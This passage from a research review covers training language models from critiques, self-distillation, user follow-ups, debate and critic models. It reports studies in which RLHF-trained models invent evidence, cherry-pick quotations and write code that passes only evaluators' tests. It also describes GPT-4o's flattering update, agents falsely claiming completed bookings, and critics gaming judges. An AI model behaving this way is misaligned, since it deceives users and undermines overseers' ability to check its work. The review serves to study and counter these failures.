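Human summaries addressed the main criticism 74.0% of the time, but this is less impressive because the same person wrote both the summary and the criticism. The model failed to fix the main fault in more than 40% of cases, even though it was given the critique.

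Simply choosing the longest revision worked better than using the model's picks. Against randomly chosen revisions, the longest won 65% of the time and the model's picks won 56%. As in Stiennon and colleagues' tests, length itself may have swayed the judges.

The results also depended on who wrote the critiques. In an earlier version of the work, the researchers wrote 100 critiques, and the resulting model beat FeedME. With 100 critiques from the hired labellers, the model did worse than FeedME. The researchers' critiques often spelled out what the new summary should include, which is close to giving a demonstration, while the labellers' critiques were more varied. Scheurer and colleagues think this may account for much of the difference.

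### Re-scoring the original attempt

Self-distillation doesn't need a revised answer, because the model re-scores the tokens of its original one with the feedback in its prompt. In *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, the self-teacher is the model that sees the feedback, and the student is the same model without it. Each token's advantage is

log π(token | feedback) − log π(token)

where both probabilities also depend on the question and on the earlier tokens. Training makes tokens with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

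In one example, the task is to write a Python function that returns all numbers from 1 to n. Qwen3-8B writes `list(range(1, n + 1))`, and the feedback is "Don't include n." Python's `range` stops just before its second argument, so removing the "+ 1" fixes the answer. With the feedback in its prompt, the model assigns similar probabilities to most tokens in its earlier answer and very different ones to the few that need to change. If the probability of the plus sign falls from 0.9 to 0.1, its advantage is log(0.1/0.9), or −2.2. If the probability of a closing bracket in the same place rises from 0.05 to 0.85, its advantage is +2.8. The advantage of a word like "return" stays near zero, so training barely changes its probability.

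GRPO, the reinforcement learning algorithm that compares several answers to one question, gives every token in an answer the same advantage. If all the answers fail, every token's advantage is zero.

The method, self-distillation policy optimisation (SDPO), minimises KL(student ‖ self-teacher) summed over the positions in the answer. The self-teacher stays fixed during each update, because otherwise the easiest way to make the two agree would be for the self-teacher to ignore the feedback. Across updates, its parameters slowly follow the student's. When the researchers let them match the student's immediately, training eventually broke down and accuracy peaked at 36%, compared with about 50% for the slower versions.

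Most people would include n in "all numbers from 1 to n", so the first answer in this example was arguably right and the feedback changed the task. SDPO still trains the model to leave n out when somebody asks the original question.

### Results on code and science

The researchers used SDPO to train Qwen3-8B on LiveCodeBench v6, a set of 131 programming contest problems from early 2025. When a program failed, the feedback gave details such as "division by zero", the line number and the input that caused the error. SDPO raised accuracy from 27.9% to 48.8%, compared with 41.2% for GRPO, and reached GRPO's final accuracy with a quarter as many attempts. Training and evaluation apparently used the same problems, with half of the tests producing the feedback and the full set grading the programs, so these scores may be a poor measure of performance on unfamiliar problems.

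SDPO also works when the only feedback is whether an answer is right or wrong, as long as some attempts succeed. A correct attempt then serves as feedback on the failed attempts at the same question. SDPO averaged 70.2% on science questions and a test of software tool use, against 66.6% for GRPO, though GRPO did better on biology with both of the models tested. SDPO's answers were on average less than a third as long as GRPO's. On one chemistry question, GRPO's model wrote 5,549 tokens, including 25 uses of "Wait", and chose the wrong option, while SDPO's model answered correctly in 764 tokens.

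On LiveCodeBench, the researchers varied what the self-teacher saw and measured the student's accuracy after 60 training steps:

| Feedback shown to the self-teacher | Student's accuracy |
|---|---|
| Test output | 39.9% |
| One of the model's own successful attempts | 42.6% |
| Both | 48.3% |
| Both, plus the original attempt | 44.5% |

Repeating the original attempt in the prompt made the self-teacher more likely to stick with it.

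They also tried a method similar to Scheurer and colleagues', fine-tuning the student on successful answers that the self-teacher wrote from scratch. It reached 42.7%, required generating twice as much text, and did more damage to the model's other abilities. Imitating a revised answer trains the model on text much of which may be unlike anything it would have written, whereas SDPO corrects the text the model actually produces.

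The self-teacher doesn't have to be able to solve the problem. In another experiment, the researchers ran SDPO on one very hard problem at a time. On most of these problems, the self-teacher never succeeded at the start of training. Yet within 2,750 attempts, SDPO found a solution in 53.2% of cases, compared with 41.5% for repeated sampling from the unchanged model. Before the first success, SDPO can use error messages to rule out bad ideas one by one, while GRPO has nothing to learn from.

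But the model has to understand the feedback. SDPO's lead over GRPO grew with the size of the Qwen3 model, and SDPO did worse than GRPO on the older Qwen2.5-1.5B.

### Revisions with a reward

SDPO's loss contains no reward, so it trusts whatever the self-teacher prefers. Song, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback*, return to revised answers but check them. The model answers a question, receives a critique and revises. Training then changes the probability of giving the revised answer to the original question, with no critique in the prompt, according to

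advantage = reward of the revision − average reward of the first attempts

Suppose a model makes eight attempts, two of them right, and after the critiques all eight revisions are right. GRPO would subtract the revisions' own average reward, so every advantage would be zero and the model would learn nothing. This formula instead subtracts the first attempts' average of 0.25, so each revision gets an advantage of 0.75. A wrong revision would get −0.25, and the model would learn to avoid it. Fine-tuning only on correct revisions lacks this negative signal and did worse in the paper's tests.

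The other method trains the model to predict the critique of its answer, alongside ordinary reinforcement learning. The model can therefore learn even when all its answers fail. When answering, it can also write its own critique and use it to revise.

Llama 3.1 8B was the learner, and a Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters wrote the critiques. The tests scored only the first answer, written without a critique:

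| | Untrained | GRPO | GRPO with critiques and revisions | Training on revisions | Predicting critiques |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knights and Knaves (logic puzzles) | 5.8% | 37.3% | 35.2% | 80.2% | 88.0% |
| Shortest path | 3.4% | 38.5% | 38.4% | 83.0% | 90.5% |
| MATH500 | 37.6% | 52.6% | 52.3% | 54.8% | 56.7% |
| LitBench (stories, out of 10) | 4.20 | 6.83 | 6.41 | 8.80 | 8.40 |
| WritingBench (out of 10) | 5.71 | 5.92 | 6.29 | 6.71 | 6.39 |

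The third column shows why the special training is necessary. Ordinary reinforcement learning over both turns taught the model to use critiques well, but its first answers on the puzzles and mathematics were no better than with plain GRPO.

The critic was almost 30 times the size of the learner, so some of the improvement may have come from the larger model's knowledge, which plain GRPO had no access to. The critiques' content also mattered, since training on revisions worked less well when Song and colleagues replaced each critique with a statement of only whether the answer was correct. The gains were much larger on the puzzles, where the test problems closely resembled the training problems, than on competition mathematics.

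### How a better teacher can make a student worse

It seems obvious that a model will improve if it moves towards a version of itself that gives better answers. Agrawal, Fein-Ashley and Rashidinejad (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Rich Feedback with Distributional DAgger*, prove that it may not. Their example has three possible answers: an excellent one worth 1, a mediocre one worth 0.5 and a bad one worth 0. The table fills it in with illustrative numbers and shows the student after moving a tenth of the way to the teacher, by two different routes:

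| | Excellent | Mediocre | Bad | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student | 10% | 60% | 30% | 0.40 |
| Self-teacher | 50% | 2% | 48% | 0.51 |
| Student after an SDPO-style step | 14% | 50% | 37% | 0.39 |
| Student after a cross-entropy step | 14% | 54% | 32% | 0.41 |

SDPO's divergence depends on the ratio between the student's and teacher's probabilities. The student gives the mediocre answer 30 times as often as the teacher, so the first step mainly makes that answer less likely. Most of the probability this frees goes to the bad answer, which was already three times as likely as the excellent one, so the student gets worse even though it moves closer to a better teacher.

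In this example the loss is temporary. If the teacher stayed fixed and the student matched it exactly, the student would end at 0.51. In real training the teacher changes along with the student, so the student may never match it.

Agrawal and colleagues also object to judging each token only by how much the model and its self-teacher disagree on that token. If a model chooses a method in its first line and the method fails ten lines later, the self-teacher may not disagree with the first line, so training corrects the line where the method fails instead. In a two-step problem they constructed, this kind of training never improves the first decision and the average reward stays at 1/3, while training that counts later consequences reaches 2/5.

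Their remedy, DistIL, minimises the cross-entropy −Σ π_teacher(token) · log π(token) at each position. To a first approximation, this mixes some of the teacher's probabilities into the student's, as in the last row of the table, so a better teacher always raises the average reward. DistIL also adds the disagreement at later tokens to the loss for earlier ones. It can work from samples of the teacher's writing, so the teacher could be a person or a model whose probabilities are hidden.

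| Average accuracy | GRPO | SDPO | DistIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science questions, Qwen3-8B | 71.1% | 73.0% | 76.1% |
| Science questions, Olmo3-7B | 62.7% | 68.8% | 71.9% |
| LiveCodeBench v6, Qwen3-8B | 40.5% | 46.7% | 48.2% |

DistIL was the best of the three on average, but SDPO still beat GRPO every time. The proofs show that SDPO can fail even with a good teacher, but these results suggest that it usually doesn't. SDPO was less stable, though. On biology, the share of questions its model solved at least once in 16 attempts dropped sharply after about 100 training steps.

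### Feedback with too little information, or too much

A self-teacher's usefulness is limited by how well it understands the feedback. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Learning with Rare Success but Rich Feedback via Reflection-Enhanced Self-Distillation*, ran SDPO with one attempt per question, so that the self-teacher never saw a successful attempt by the same model. Performance fell substantially on a task of labelling financial terms. They argue that an error message shows that an attempt failed, but not which decision caused the failure.

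The model wrote an explanation of each failure and kept a list of lessons for later questions, and the self-teacher received both. On a task of writing programs in an unfamiliar puzzle language, accuracy was 35.8%, compared with 0.6% for a version of SDPO without these notes. On LiveCodeBench, test output alone had raised accuracy from 27.9% to 39.9%, perhaps because Qwen3 already knew Python well enough to interpret the errors.

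A model may explain its own failures incorrectly. In their survey, Tayal and colleagues note that a model can misidentify the cause of an error even when a tool reports the error accurately. They also note that self-correction gets worse when the critic shares the writer's blind spots, especially in smaller models.

For agents that act over many steps, raw feedback has brought only modest gains. Guo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Environmental Feedback Modeling Matters*, used τ-bench, where an agent serves simulated retail customers. The figures show how often the agent succeeded at least once in four attempts:

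| Training | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27.2% | 35.7% |
| SDPO with the results of the agent's actions | 30.4% | 36.8% |
| SDPO with true answers and verdicts as well | 22.5% | 30.6% |
| GRPO | 33.3% | 39.1% |
| Self-distillation plus predicting the feedback | 38.7% | 43.2% |

In a separate run with the smaller model, the self-teacher succeeded 30.1% of the time and the student 29.4%, so the student had little to learn from the self-teacher. Training the model to predict what would happen after each action, much as Song and colleagues trained theirs to predict critiques, raised the self-teacher to 46.7% and the student to 38.7%. A different setting produced a better self-teacher (49.1%) but a worse student (36.5%), which fits the objection that a stronger teacher doesn't guarantee a stronger student.

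The third row of the table is the strangest result, because the self-teacher had more information and the student ended up worse than with no training. One possible reason is leakage. *LANPO* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) let a model see the correct answer to a mathematics problem while attempting it during training. The model's training accuracy rose sharply, but it did no better on new problems than with plain GRPO, because it had learned to use the answer, which it wouldn't have in the test.

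SDPO may give the answer to the self-teacher, but never to the student. If the self-teacher favours tokens that state the answer without deriving it, the student learns to state results it has no way to work out. Guo and colleagues' experiment doesn't establish that this happened.

Li and colleagues prevent leakage by having the model criticise its earlier attempts without information about whether they were right. With this change, average accuracy on four mathematics tests rose from 42.8% under GRPO to 44.3% for a 7-billion-parameter model, and from 62.3% to 64.0% for a 14-billion-parameter model. They also tried showing the model solutions to other problems. At first the model made no use of these solutions, and they helped only when they came from similar problems and were reduced to general principles.

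The most useful feedback may be a comment on the step that went wrong. Kara and Ersoy (2026), in *The Role of Feedback Alignment in Self-Distillation*, compared three kinds of feedback on a model's reasoning. Step-by-step critiques from a second model beat self-distillation from a reference solution by 5.3 percentage points and GRPO with a right-or-wrong reward by 16.1. The critiques changed the model's probabilities mainly where the reasoning failed. A reference solution may follow a different route, so the self-teacher can penalize sound steps.

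### Learning from users' next messages

People wrote the critiques of Scheurer and colleagues' summaries, but most later work took its feedback from test programs, simulated environments or other models. Chatbot users often write critiques without being asked, and Kleine Buening and colleagues applied self-distillation to these users' messages.

In one example, a user asks for a YES or NO answer to whether water is wet. The chatbot replies with a full sentence beginning "YES", and the user writes "I said YES or NO only." When the program adds this complaint to the original prompt as a "future user message" and re-scores the reply, the words after "YES" become much less likely. Training then makes those words less likely even when the prompt doesn't include the complaint. Nobody has to label the message as a complaint or decide what it refers to.

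The conversations came from WildChat, a collection of real exchanges with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The researchers used a selected subset of about 14,000 that had at least one follow-up, which gave them some 50,000 examples. They trained four models and tested them on general helpfulness (AlpacaEval), exact instructions (IFEval), and two parts of a harder test called ArenaHard:

| Before → after | AlpacaEval | IFEval | ArenaHard, maths and code | ArenaHard, creative writing |
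|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 37.9 → 46.1 | 81.9 → 83.2 | 9.0 → 7.8 | 8.0 → 7.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 49.3 → 51.9 | 83.9 → 85.0 | 14.0 → 15.5 | 13.7 → 16.2 |
| Olmo3-7B (supervised) | 34.3 → 35.2 | 80.2 → 80.6 | 2.4 → 2.4 | 1.4 → 1.4 |
| Olmo3-7B (preference-trained) | 50.4 → 51.8 | 80.2 → 80.4 | 1.7 → 2.0 | 8.2 → 10.0 |

Most of the changes are small, but nearly all are improvements, which is encouraging for such messy data. The models were also learning from complaints about other models' answers. Training them on complaints about their own answers would fit the theory better and might work better.

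Much of what users write after a model's reply isn't feedback. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) used GPT-4o to classify users' messages in real conversations. Of the messages after the opening request, about 55% were new requests, 36% were retries with some feedback, 7% repeated the request without feedback, and fewer than 2% expressed approval. A satisfied user usually moves on or leaves, so the data contain many complaints and little praise. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) calls such feedback "noisy as a learning signal" in its subtitle.

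Kleine Buening and colleagues report that their method is robust to irrelevant follow-ups. This makes sense, because a request for a pasta recipe gives no grounds for revising an earlier answer about tax. A mistaken correction is harder to handle because it is relevant to the earlier answer.

### When the critique is wrong

Suppose a model correctly names Canberra as the capital of Australia, and the user replies, "No, it's Sydney." If the model tends to resist false corrections, adding the reply to its prompt might lower the probability of "Canberra" only from 95% to 93%, for an advantage of −0.02, and training would change almost nothing. If the model tends to defer to users, the probability of "Canberra" might fall to 30%, for an advantage of −1.15, while "Sydney" rises from 4% to 68%, for an advantage of +2.83. Training would then push the model towards answering "Sydney" for everyone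 who asks.

The formula doesn't test whether the critique is correct. The only protection against a wrong critique is the model's own judgement, which is weakest on the subjects it knows least about. A model that gives in too easily during conversations would also learn the most from users' mistakes. *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* lists misleading feedback among the method's limitations, but the feedback in its main experiments came from running code, which rarely misreports whether a program crashed.

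Imitating revisions is open to the same error, and the selection step makes it worse. Suppose a labeller misreads a post and complains that the summary fails to mention a divorce. The model picks the revision that best incorporates the feedback, so it will probably choose one that adds the divorce, and the invented fact becomes part of a training example. A mistaken comparison can't introduce a new falsehood in this way, because it can only favour one of two existing answers.

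Song and colleagues' method scores each revision against the original question, so a revision that follows a bad critique to a wrong answer gets a negative advantage. This safeguard works for logic puzzles, where a program can check the answer. For stories, another model scores the revision and may make the same mistakes as the critic.

*Learning through Discernment* (Kongsilp, 2026) examined what happens when errors like these build up over time, using simulated users and small models of 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters. Each model attempted 30 tasks a day, trained overnight on the attempts a judge had accepted, and started the next day from the updated version. Kongsilp ran 127 of these "lives", some lasting a simulated year. The training is simpler than self-distillation because it only imitates whole attempts, but it raises the same question of whether to believe the user.

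In some lives, a separate model classified the user's reaction as success or failure. An early version classified "Thank you so much for trying! I'll look on my own" as full praise. The next version was trained on harder examples but still mistook politely giving up for approval, and three of its five lives on an online shopping task collapsed after the first night's training. A third version first checked whether the user had given a clear verdict. For two weeks, four of its five lives stayed close to the results of training on true outcomes. They then declined slowly, apparently because too few attempts were accepted, though the accepted ones were still mostly good.

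Across 97 of the two-week lives, models tended to end up worse when a larger share of the accepted attempts had failed (rank correlation −0.81). Bigger models might resist bad lessons better, and real users may behave differently from simulated ones.

On the shopping task, the simulated users knew whether they had got what they asked for. Kongsilp also ran the experiment on τ²-bench, where the customer sees the conversation but not the company's database. An agent could say that it had changed a booking when it hadn't, and the customer would thank it. The reading model interpreted the customers' reactions correctly, yet 80% of the attempts it accepted were failures. A better reading model would not have helped, because the customers didn't know that anything had gone wrong.

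## Experiments in which people approved wrong answers

Kongsilp's simulated customers approved failed bookings because they couldn't see the company's database. Real people often have the evidence in front of them but little time to read it. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained models with RLHF and asked people to judge the models' answers from before and after the training. The tasks had known answers, so the researchers could measure approval and correctness separately.

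### Stories and programs against the clock

The reading task used QuALITY, a set of questions about passages of roughly 5,000 tokens. The researchers cut each question down to two options, the right one and the most tempting wrong one. The model picked an option and argued for it. A labeller then had three minutes to decide which option was right, with access to both the argument and the passage. In the programming task, the model wrote a Python program, and a labeller had ten minutes to decide whether it worked. Labellers could run the program on their own tests. A program counted as correct only if it passed all of the dataset's tests, 34 on average. Thirty-five people judged the reading answers and ten students judged the programs, with extra pay for correct verdicts.

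The models had about 7 billion parameters and trained with PPO against one of three rewards. For reading, one reward model learned from people's judgements of arguments about such stories. Another learned from votes on Chatbot Arena, a public site where users compare two models' answers. For programming, a program earned the reward if it passed the two easiest tests. This imitates people in a pilot study, who wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program. The reward correlated with people's verdicts at 0.59, almost as well as those verdicts correlated with one another (0.63).

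| Task and reward | Change in approval | Verdicts that were wrong | Wrong answers that labellers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena reward model | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three. In the first row, labellers choosing between two options were wrong 58.5% of the time, worse than the 50% expected from guessing. The last column covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so a change in which questions it failed can't explain the rise. Labellers also spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540) and wrote more varied tests for them, so they were not putting in less effort.

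The models made up evidence both before and after training. Before training, some of it was nonsense, and an argument might switch from defending one option to defending the other. After training, the made-up evidence was more convincing. On a question about open-access journals, the trained model supported the wrong option with invented quotations full of economic statistics, and a labeller commented that the statistics indicated the answer was correct. The trained model also picked out real fragments of the passage that seemed to favour a wrong answer, which is the cherry-picking that Nakano and colleagues had expected from WebGPT. These selective quotations were difficult even for labellers who checked the passage.

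Wrong programs from the untrained model usually failed the first test a labeller wrote, but those from the trained model could pass all three to five of the labeller's tests. In one published pair, the trained model's program passed every test the labeller tried but only 26.8% of the dataset's tests, while the untrained model's program passed 58.3% of the dataset's tests. The trained model's programs were also harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, so labellers relied on running tests instead of following the code.

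### What was wrong with the reward

Two years later the reading result looks weaker. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found from the released code that the reward model was never given the story. It received only the question, the two options and the argument, so it could reward an argument only for how it sounded. The model being trained received a story cut off after a few hundred tokens. They used GPT-4o to check whether the shortened stories contained enough information to answer the question, and it classified 86% to 88% of them as insufficient. Because the model usually couldn't find the answer and was rewarded for sounding right, it had little else to learn. In their own runs of the original setup, the trained model gave the same letter, A or B, about 98% of the time.

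Chandna and colleagues then fixed the version with the Chatbot Arena reward model. They gave both models the full story, replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1 and had the model reason before answering. Training now raised accuracy from 49% to 72%, which is close to the opposite of the original result, though several things had changed at once. When they shortened the story again and kept the other changes, accuracy stayed near chance, but the original pattern of rising reward and falling accuracy didn't return. So the missing text explains why the model failed to improve, but something else, perhaps the older model, must have contributed to accuracy falling as reward rose.

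They didn't repeat the human study, the other reading experiment or the programming training. But they found that the programming setup cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged the dense code that labellers found hard to read.

This criticism removes most of the reading experiments' support for the claim that ordinary RLHF teaches models to mislead. But the finding about people still holds, because the labellers had the whole passage and, within three minutes, accepted about two-thirds of the wrong answers from a model trained on persuasiveness. The faulty reward is also less unusual than it looks. A developer who has the story should show it to the reward model, but often nobody has the full evidence. For example, WebGPT's reward model received only the extracts that WebGPT had selected to quote.

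### Votes and citation counts

Wen and colleagues paid people to find the right answer, but most feedback on commercial chatbots comes from users, who vote for whichever answer they like. Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Search Arena*, collected 12,652 such votes over seven weeks in spring 2025. A user asked a question, two anonymous models with web search answered it, and the user could vote for one of them.

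To find out which features went with winning, the researchers took the formula that relates reward-model scores to preferences and added a term for each feature:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B) + b · d)

Now r is the general strength of the model that wrote the answer, d is the normalised difference between the two answers in some feature, such as the number of citations, and b is the weight that best fits the votes. The last column below converts each weight into the chance that an answer wins if it leads by one unit of d and is otherwise evenly matched.

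| Feature | Weight b | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.334 | 58% |
| Number of citations | 0.209 | 55% |
| Citations that support the claim | 0.29 | 57% |
| Citations irrelevant to the claim | 0.27 | 57% |
| Citations that contradict the claim | not significant | – |

Irrelevant citations were associated with winning almost exactly as strongly as citations that supported the claim. Both estimates come from about 800 conversations, in which Gemini 2.5 Flash compared each claim with the page it cited, and experts checked a sample of its labels. The "irrelevant" group included pages only loosely related to the claim, connections that the model had made up, and claims that differed slightly from the source.

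The regression can't show that citations caused the votes, and Miroyan and colleagues describe their analysis as purely correlational. Longer answers have room for more citations and also win more often. An answer with many citations, some of them irrelevant, may win because it covers more of the topic. Testing whether citations cause votes would take an experiment that adds irrelevant citations to one of two identical answers, chosen at random. The lack of a measured effect for contradicting citations is also ambiguous, because users might notice some of them, or there might be too few to measure an effect.

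The votes hardly differ between citations that support a claim and citations that don't. A reward model trained on them would therefore get little signal for telling the two apart, whereas WebGPT's labellers had instructions to check for support. The votes don't show that people approved wrong answers, because nobody established whether the winning answers were true, and a true claim can carry a citation that doesn't support it.

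### The flattering update to GPT-4o

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, which then had about 500 million weekly users. OpenAI had trained the update partly on users' approval. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's system prompt on the night of Sunday 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day.

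OpenAI first said, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. It gave a fuller account on 2 May in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). Reinforcement learning for ChatGPT combines several reward signals, and the update had added one based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. OpenAI considers this signal useful in general, because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but users' feedback can favour agreeable answers. The company's early assessment was that the new signal and several other changes, each of which had looked good separately, together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. The account doesn't compare training runs with and without the thumbs data, so how much that data contributed is unknown.

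OpenAI's automatic evaluations of the update looked good, but none of those used to decide on a release measured sycophancy. In a small trial, users seemed to like the new version, though some expert testers said that it felt slightly off. The company released the update based on the users' response and later called this "the wrong call". The trial was unlikely to catch the problem because it relied on the same kind of judgement as the training, and people who give flattery a thumbs-up will probably like it in a trial too.

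OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before releases and to let behaviour problems block a launch even when the metrics look good. It also promised to give more weight to hands-on testing and to add a trial phase for volunteers. It kept using user feedback but said it would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. The evidence is a company's account of its own mistake, not a controlled experiment, and flattery often can't be marked as a wrong answer. Still, the episode shows that sycophancy can get past a large developer's tests and reach the public.

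### Debate as help for the judge

Nakano and colleagues had proposed debate as a remedy for one-sided references. In a debate, two models argue for different answers, and a person or another model judges the argument. If one debater gives the misleading "Yes" about carrots, the other has a strong incentive to quote the paragraph that answer omits.

The clearest success with human judges is in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024). This study also used two-option questions from QuALITY, but its judges never saw the story. Two copies of GPT-4 Turbo, which had access to the story, argued for opposite answers over three rounds. They could quote the story, and a program marked a quotation as verified only if it matched the text. For comparison, a single adviser argued for one answer, which was correct half the time.

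Judges who saw only the question and the answer options were right 60% of the time. Accuracy was 78% with a single adviser and 88% with a debate. In earlier research, people who could read the story scored 89% on similar questions, though the ones Khan and colleagues selected were probably somewhat easier. Letting judges question the debaters made no difference.

In Wen and colleagues' experiments, persuasiveness led people to approve wrong answers. But when Khan and colleagues selected for more persuasive arguments, AI judges became more accurate in debates, though less accurate with a single adviser. A single adviser arguing for the wrong answer becomes more convincing, and nobody contradicts it. In a debate, both sides become more convincing, and the side arguing for the correct answer gained more.

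The researchers read every debate in which a human judge had chosen wrongly. Most often, the debater with the right answer had made a weak case, usually by picking poor quotations. The researchers also warned that the result depends on verified quotations. Without them, the debater with the wrong answer could invent a different story, and the judge would have no way to tell.

Later experiments tested debate on real-world questions, about which people already have opinions. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people judged claims about COVID-19 more accurately after a debate than after hearing a single adviser. Among people who held mainstream scientific views, a single adviser who argued against their initial belief lowered accuracy from 65.5% to 52.6%.

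*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), the newest human experiment, found a smaller benefit from debate than the 2024 experiment did. The researchers recruited 507 people across five conditions and asked them about little-known developments in science and technology. They balanced the groups so that about half of the people started with a false belief about the general topic. Claude Opus 4.5 played both debaters. Debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while accuracy with a single adviser changed little, from 51.3% to 48.8%.

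The 16-point gain is statistically significant, but 57.6% isn't far above the 50% expected from guessing. The percentages are consistent with a group of 92 people, which would give a margin of error of about 10 points either way. A larger pool, which adds people who read a debate before discussing it in a group, reached 61.3% accuracy. Group discussion didn't improve accuracy, but combining people's separate verdicts in a confidence-weighted vote reached 65.3%.

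A difference in evidence probably explains part of the gap between 88% and 58%. Khan and colleagues' judges could rely on verified extracts from a text that settled the question, while the 2026 judges read claims of at most 100 words a turn from two confident models. The earlier judges had also been selected and trained. If evidence is the main reason, debate and WebGPT's references need to be used together.

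Carro and colleagues got mixed results when AI models did the judging. With no beliefs planted in advance, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4% but lowered that of Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, from 72.3% to 47.5%. These results matter because automatic judges have replaced people in much of current training.

### A critic beside the labeller

A model can also help a labeller by writing a critique of the answer. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes how OpenAI researchers trained CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4, to find mistakes in code. They paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into programs written by ChatGPT and record them, so that there were known bugs to find. The contractors also tested each bug against an existing critic and were asked to keep only those it missed at least once in three tries.

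Other contractors from the same pool then reviewed the programs. They had a median of five years' experience with Python, could run the code and consult manuals, and took about 50 minutes per program. CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT both caught substantially more of the inserted bugs than these reviewers did. On mistakes that ChatGPT had made by itself, raters preferred model-written critiques to human ones 63% of the time. CriticGPT also found hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training data that labellers had rated "flawless", most of which was not code.

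CriticGPT sometimes reported bugs that didn't exist, which could lead a labeller to reject good code. Longer critiques caught more real bugs but also contained more false ones and more quibbles. Contractors who started from CriticGPT's draft often deleted its comments, and the combined reviews caught about as many bugs as the model alone, with fewer invented ones. These reviews were also more thorough than those by unaided contractors. The tests scored the written reviews, so they don't directly show how much a critic improves a labeller's final verdict, or what happens to a model trained on such verdicts.

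Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, did train a model this way, though with an AI judge instead of people. One copy of a Gemini model solved mathematics problems, another copy critiqued the solution, and a weaker Gemini model decided whether the answer was right. Reinforcement learning trained the solver to win the judge's approval and the critic to prevent it. The researchers used the true answers only to measure accuracy, not in training.

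Without the critic, the judge's scores kept rising while accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then fell. With the critic, accuracy reached 74.7% and stayed there for much longer. Training directly on the true answers gave 77.3% accuracy, so the critic closed about 45% of the gap. The stability matters more than the two extra points because, on questions without an answer key, a developer can't see when accuracy peaks and so doesn't know when to stop training.

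A critic that trains to win has the same incentive to fool the judge as the model it criticises. In early runs, its critiques grew longer and it won on almost every problem because the judge favoured length. Kenton and colleagues fixed this with a 150-word limit, though this cut short some explanations that might have helped. They think debate training without such restraints would probably lead to gaming the judge by default. They also describe a study from the same year by Wells and colleagues in which the solver improved but the critic learned to sway the judge with spurious objections.

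### Whether experts, time or automatic checks are enough

A simpler response is that the labellers were rushed or didn't know enough about the subject, and that developers should hire experts, give labellers more time or use a program to check the answers.

There is good evidence for this on some tasks. People reading without a time limit produced the answer key for QuALITY, so time was clearly enough for that task. When Wen and colleagues rewarded a model for true correctness instead of a stand-in for human approval, it gave more correct answers, and its remaining errors misled people far less often. In the mathematics experiment, the automatic answer checker beat every arrangement with a judge. OpenAI's expert testers sensed that something was wrong with GPT-4o when the users in the trial didn't.

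The experienced programmers compared with CriticGPT had 50 minutes per review and a working computer, yet they missed more bugs than the model did. McAleese and colleagues attribute this mostly to short reviews, then to gaps in knowledge of particular software libraries and to the difficulty of the bugs. Better experts surely exist, as they acknowledge, but these programmers supplied ChatGPT's training data. At 50 minutes each, WebGPT's comparisons would have taken five times as long. Experts also help only if someone acts on what they say, which OpenAI didn't do in April 2025.

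An automatic check works when it covers everything that matters. The reward in Wen and colleagues' programming task was an automatic check, and the model learned to pass its two easy tests without getting better at the task. The dataset's full set of tests revealed this only because someone had already written them. No such set exists for a long answer about vitamin A, so someone has to decide whether the answer leaves out anything important. Automatic checks therefore seem right for mathematics and well-tested code, but much weaker for the kind of question that WebGPT answered.

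### The missing test of hindsight methods

Wen and colleagues trained their models with PPO. None of these studies compared approval with correctness for a model trained by hindsight relabelling, feedback conditioning or self-distillation. The argument that hindsight methods would also learn to win approval for false answers is therefore based on a derivation rather than an experiment. That derivation covers feedback conditioning and shows that an answer's probability grows with its approval rate. Kongsilp's simulation is the closest to an experimental test, but its users weren't real and its training only imitated accepted attempts.

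The programming task would suit such an experiment. Labellers would have ten minutes to mark each program good or bad. One copy of a model would train on all the programs with their verdicts attached, and another would train with PPO, using the same verdicts as rewards. Researchers would then run the full set of tests to see how many of the programs labellers approved from each copy worked. Since one round of conditioning changes a model only mildly, several rounds with fresh verdicts each time would make the comparison with PPO fairer.
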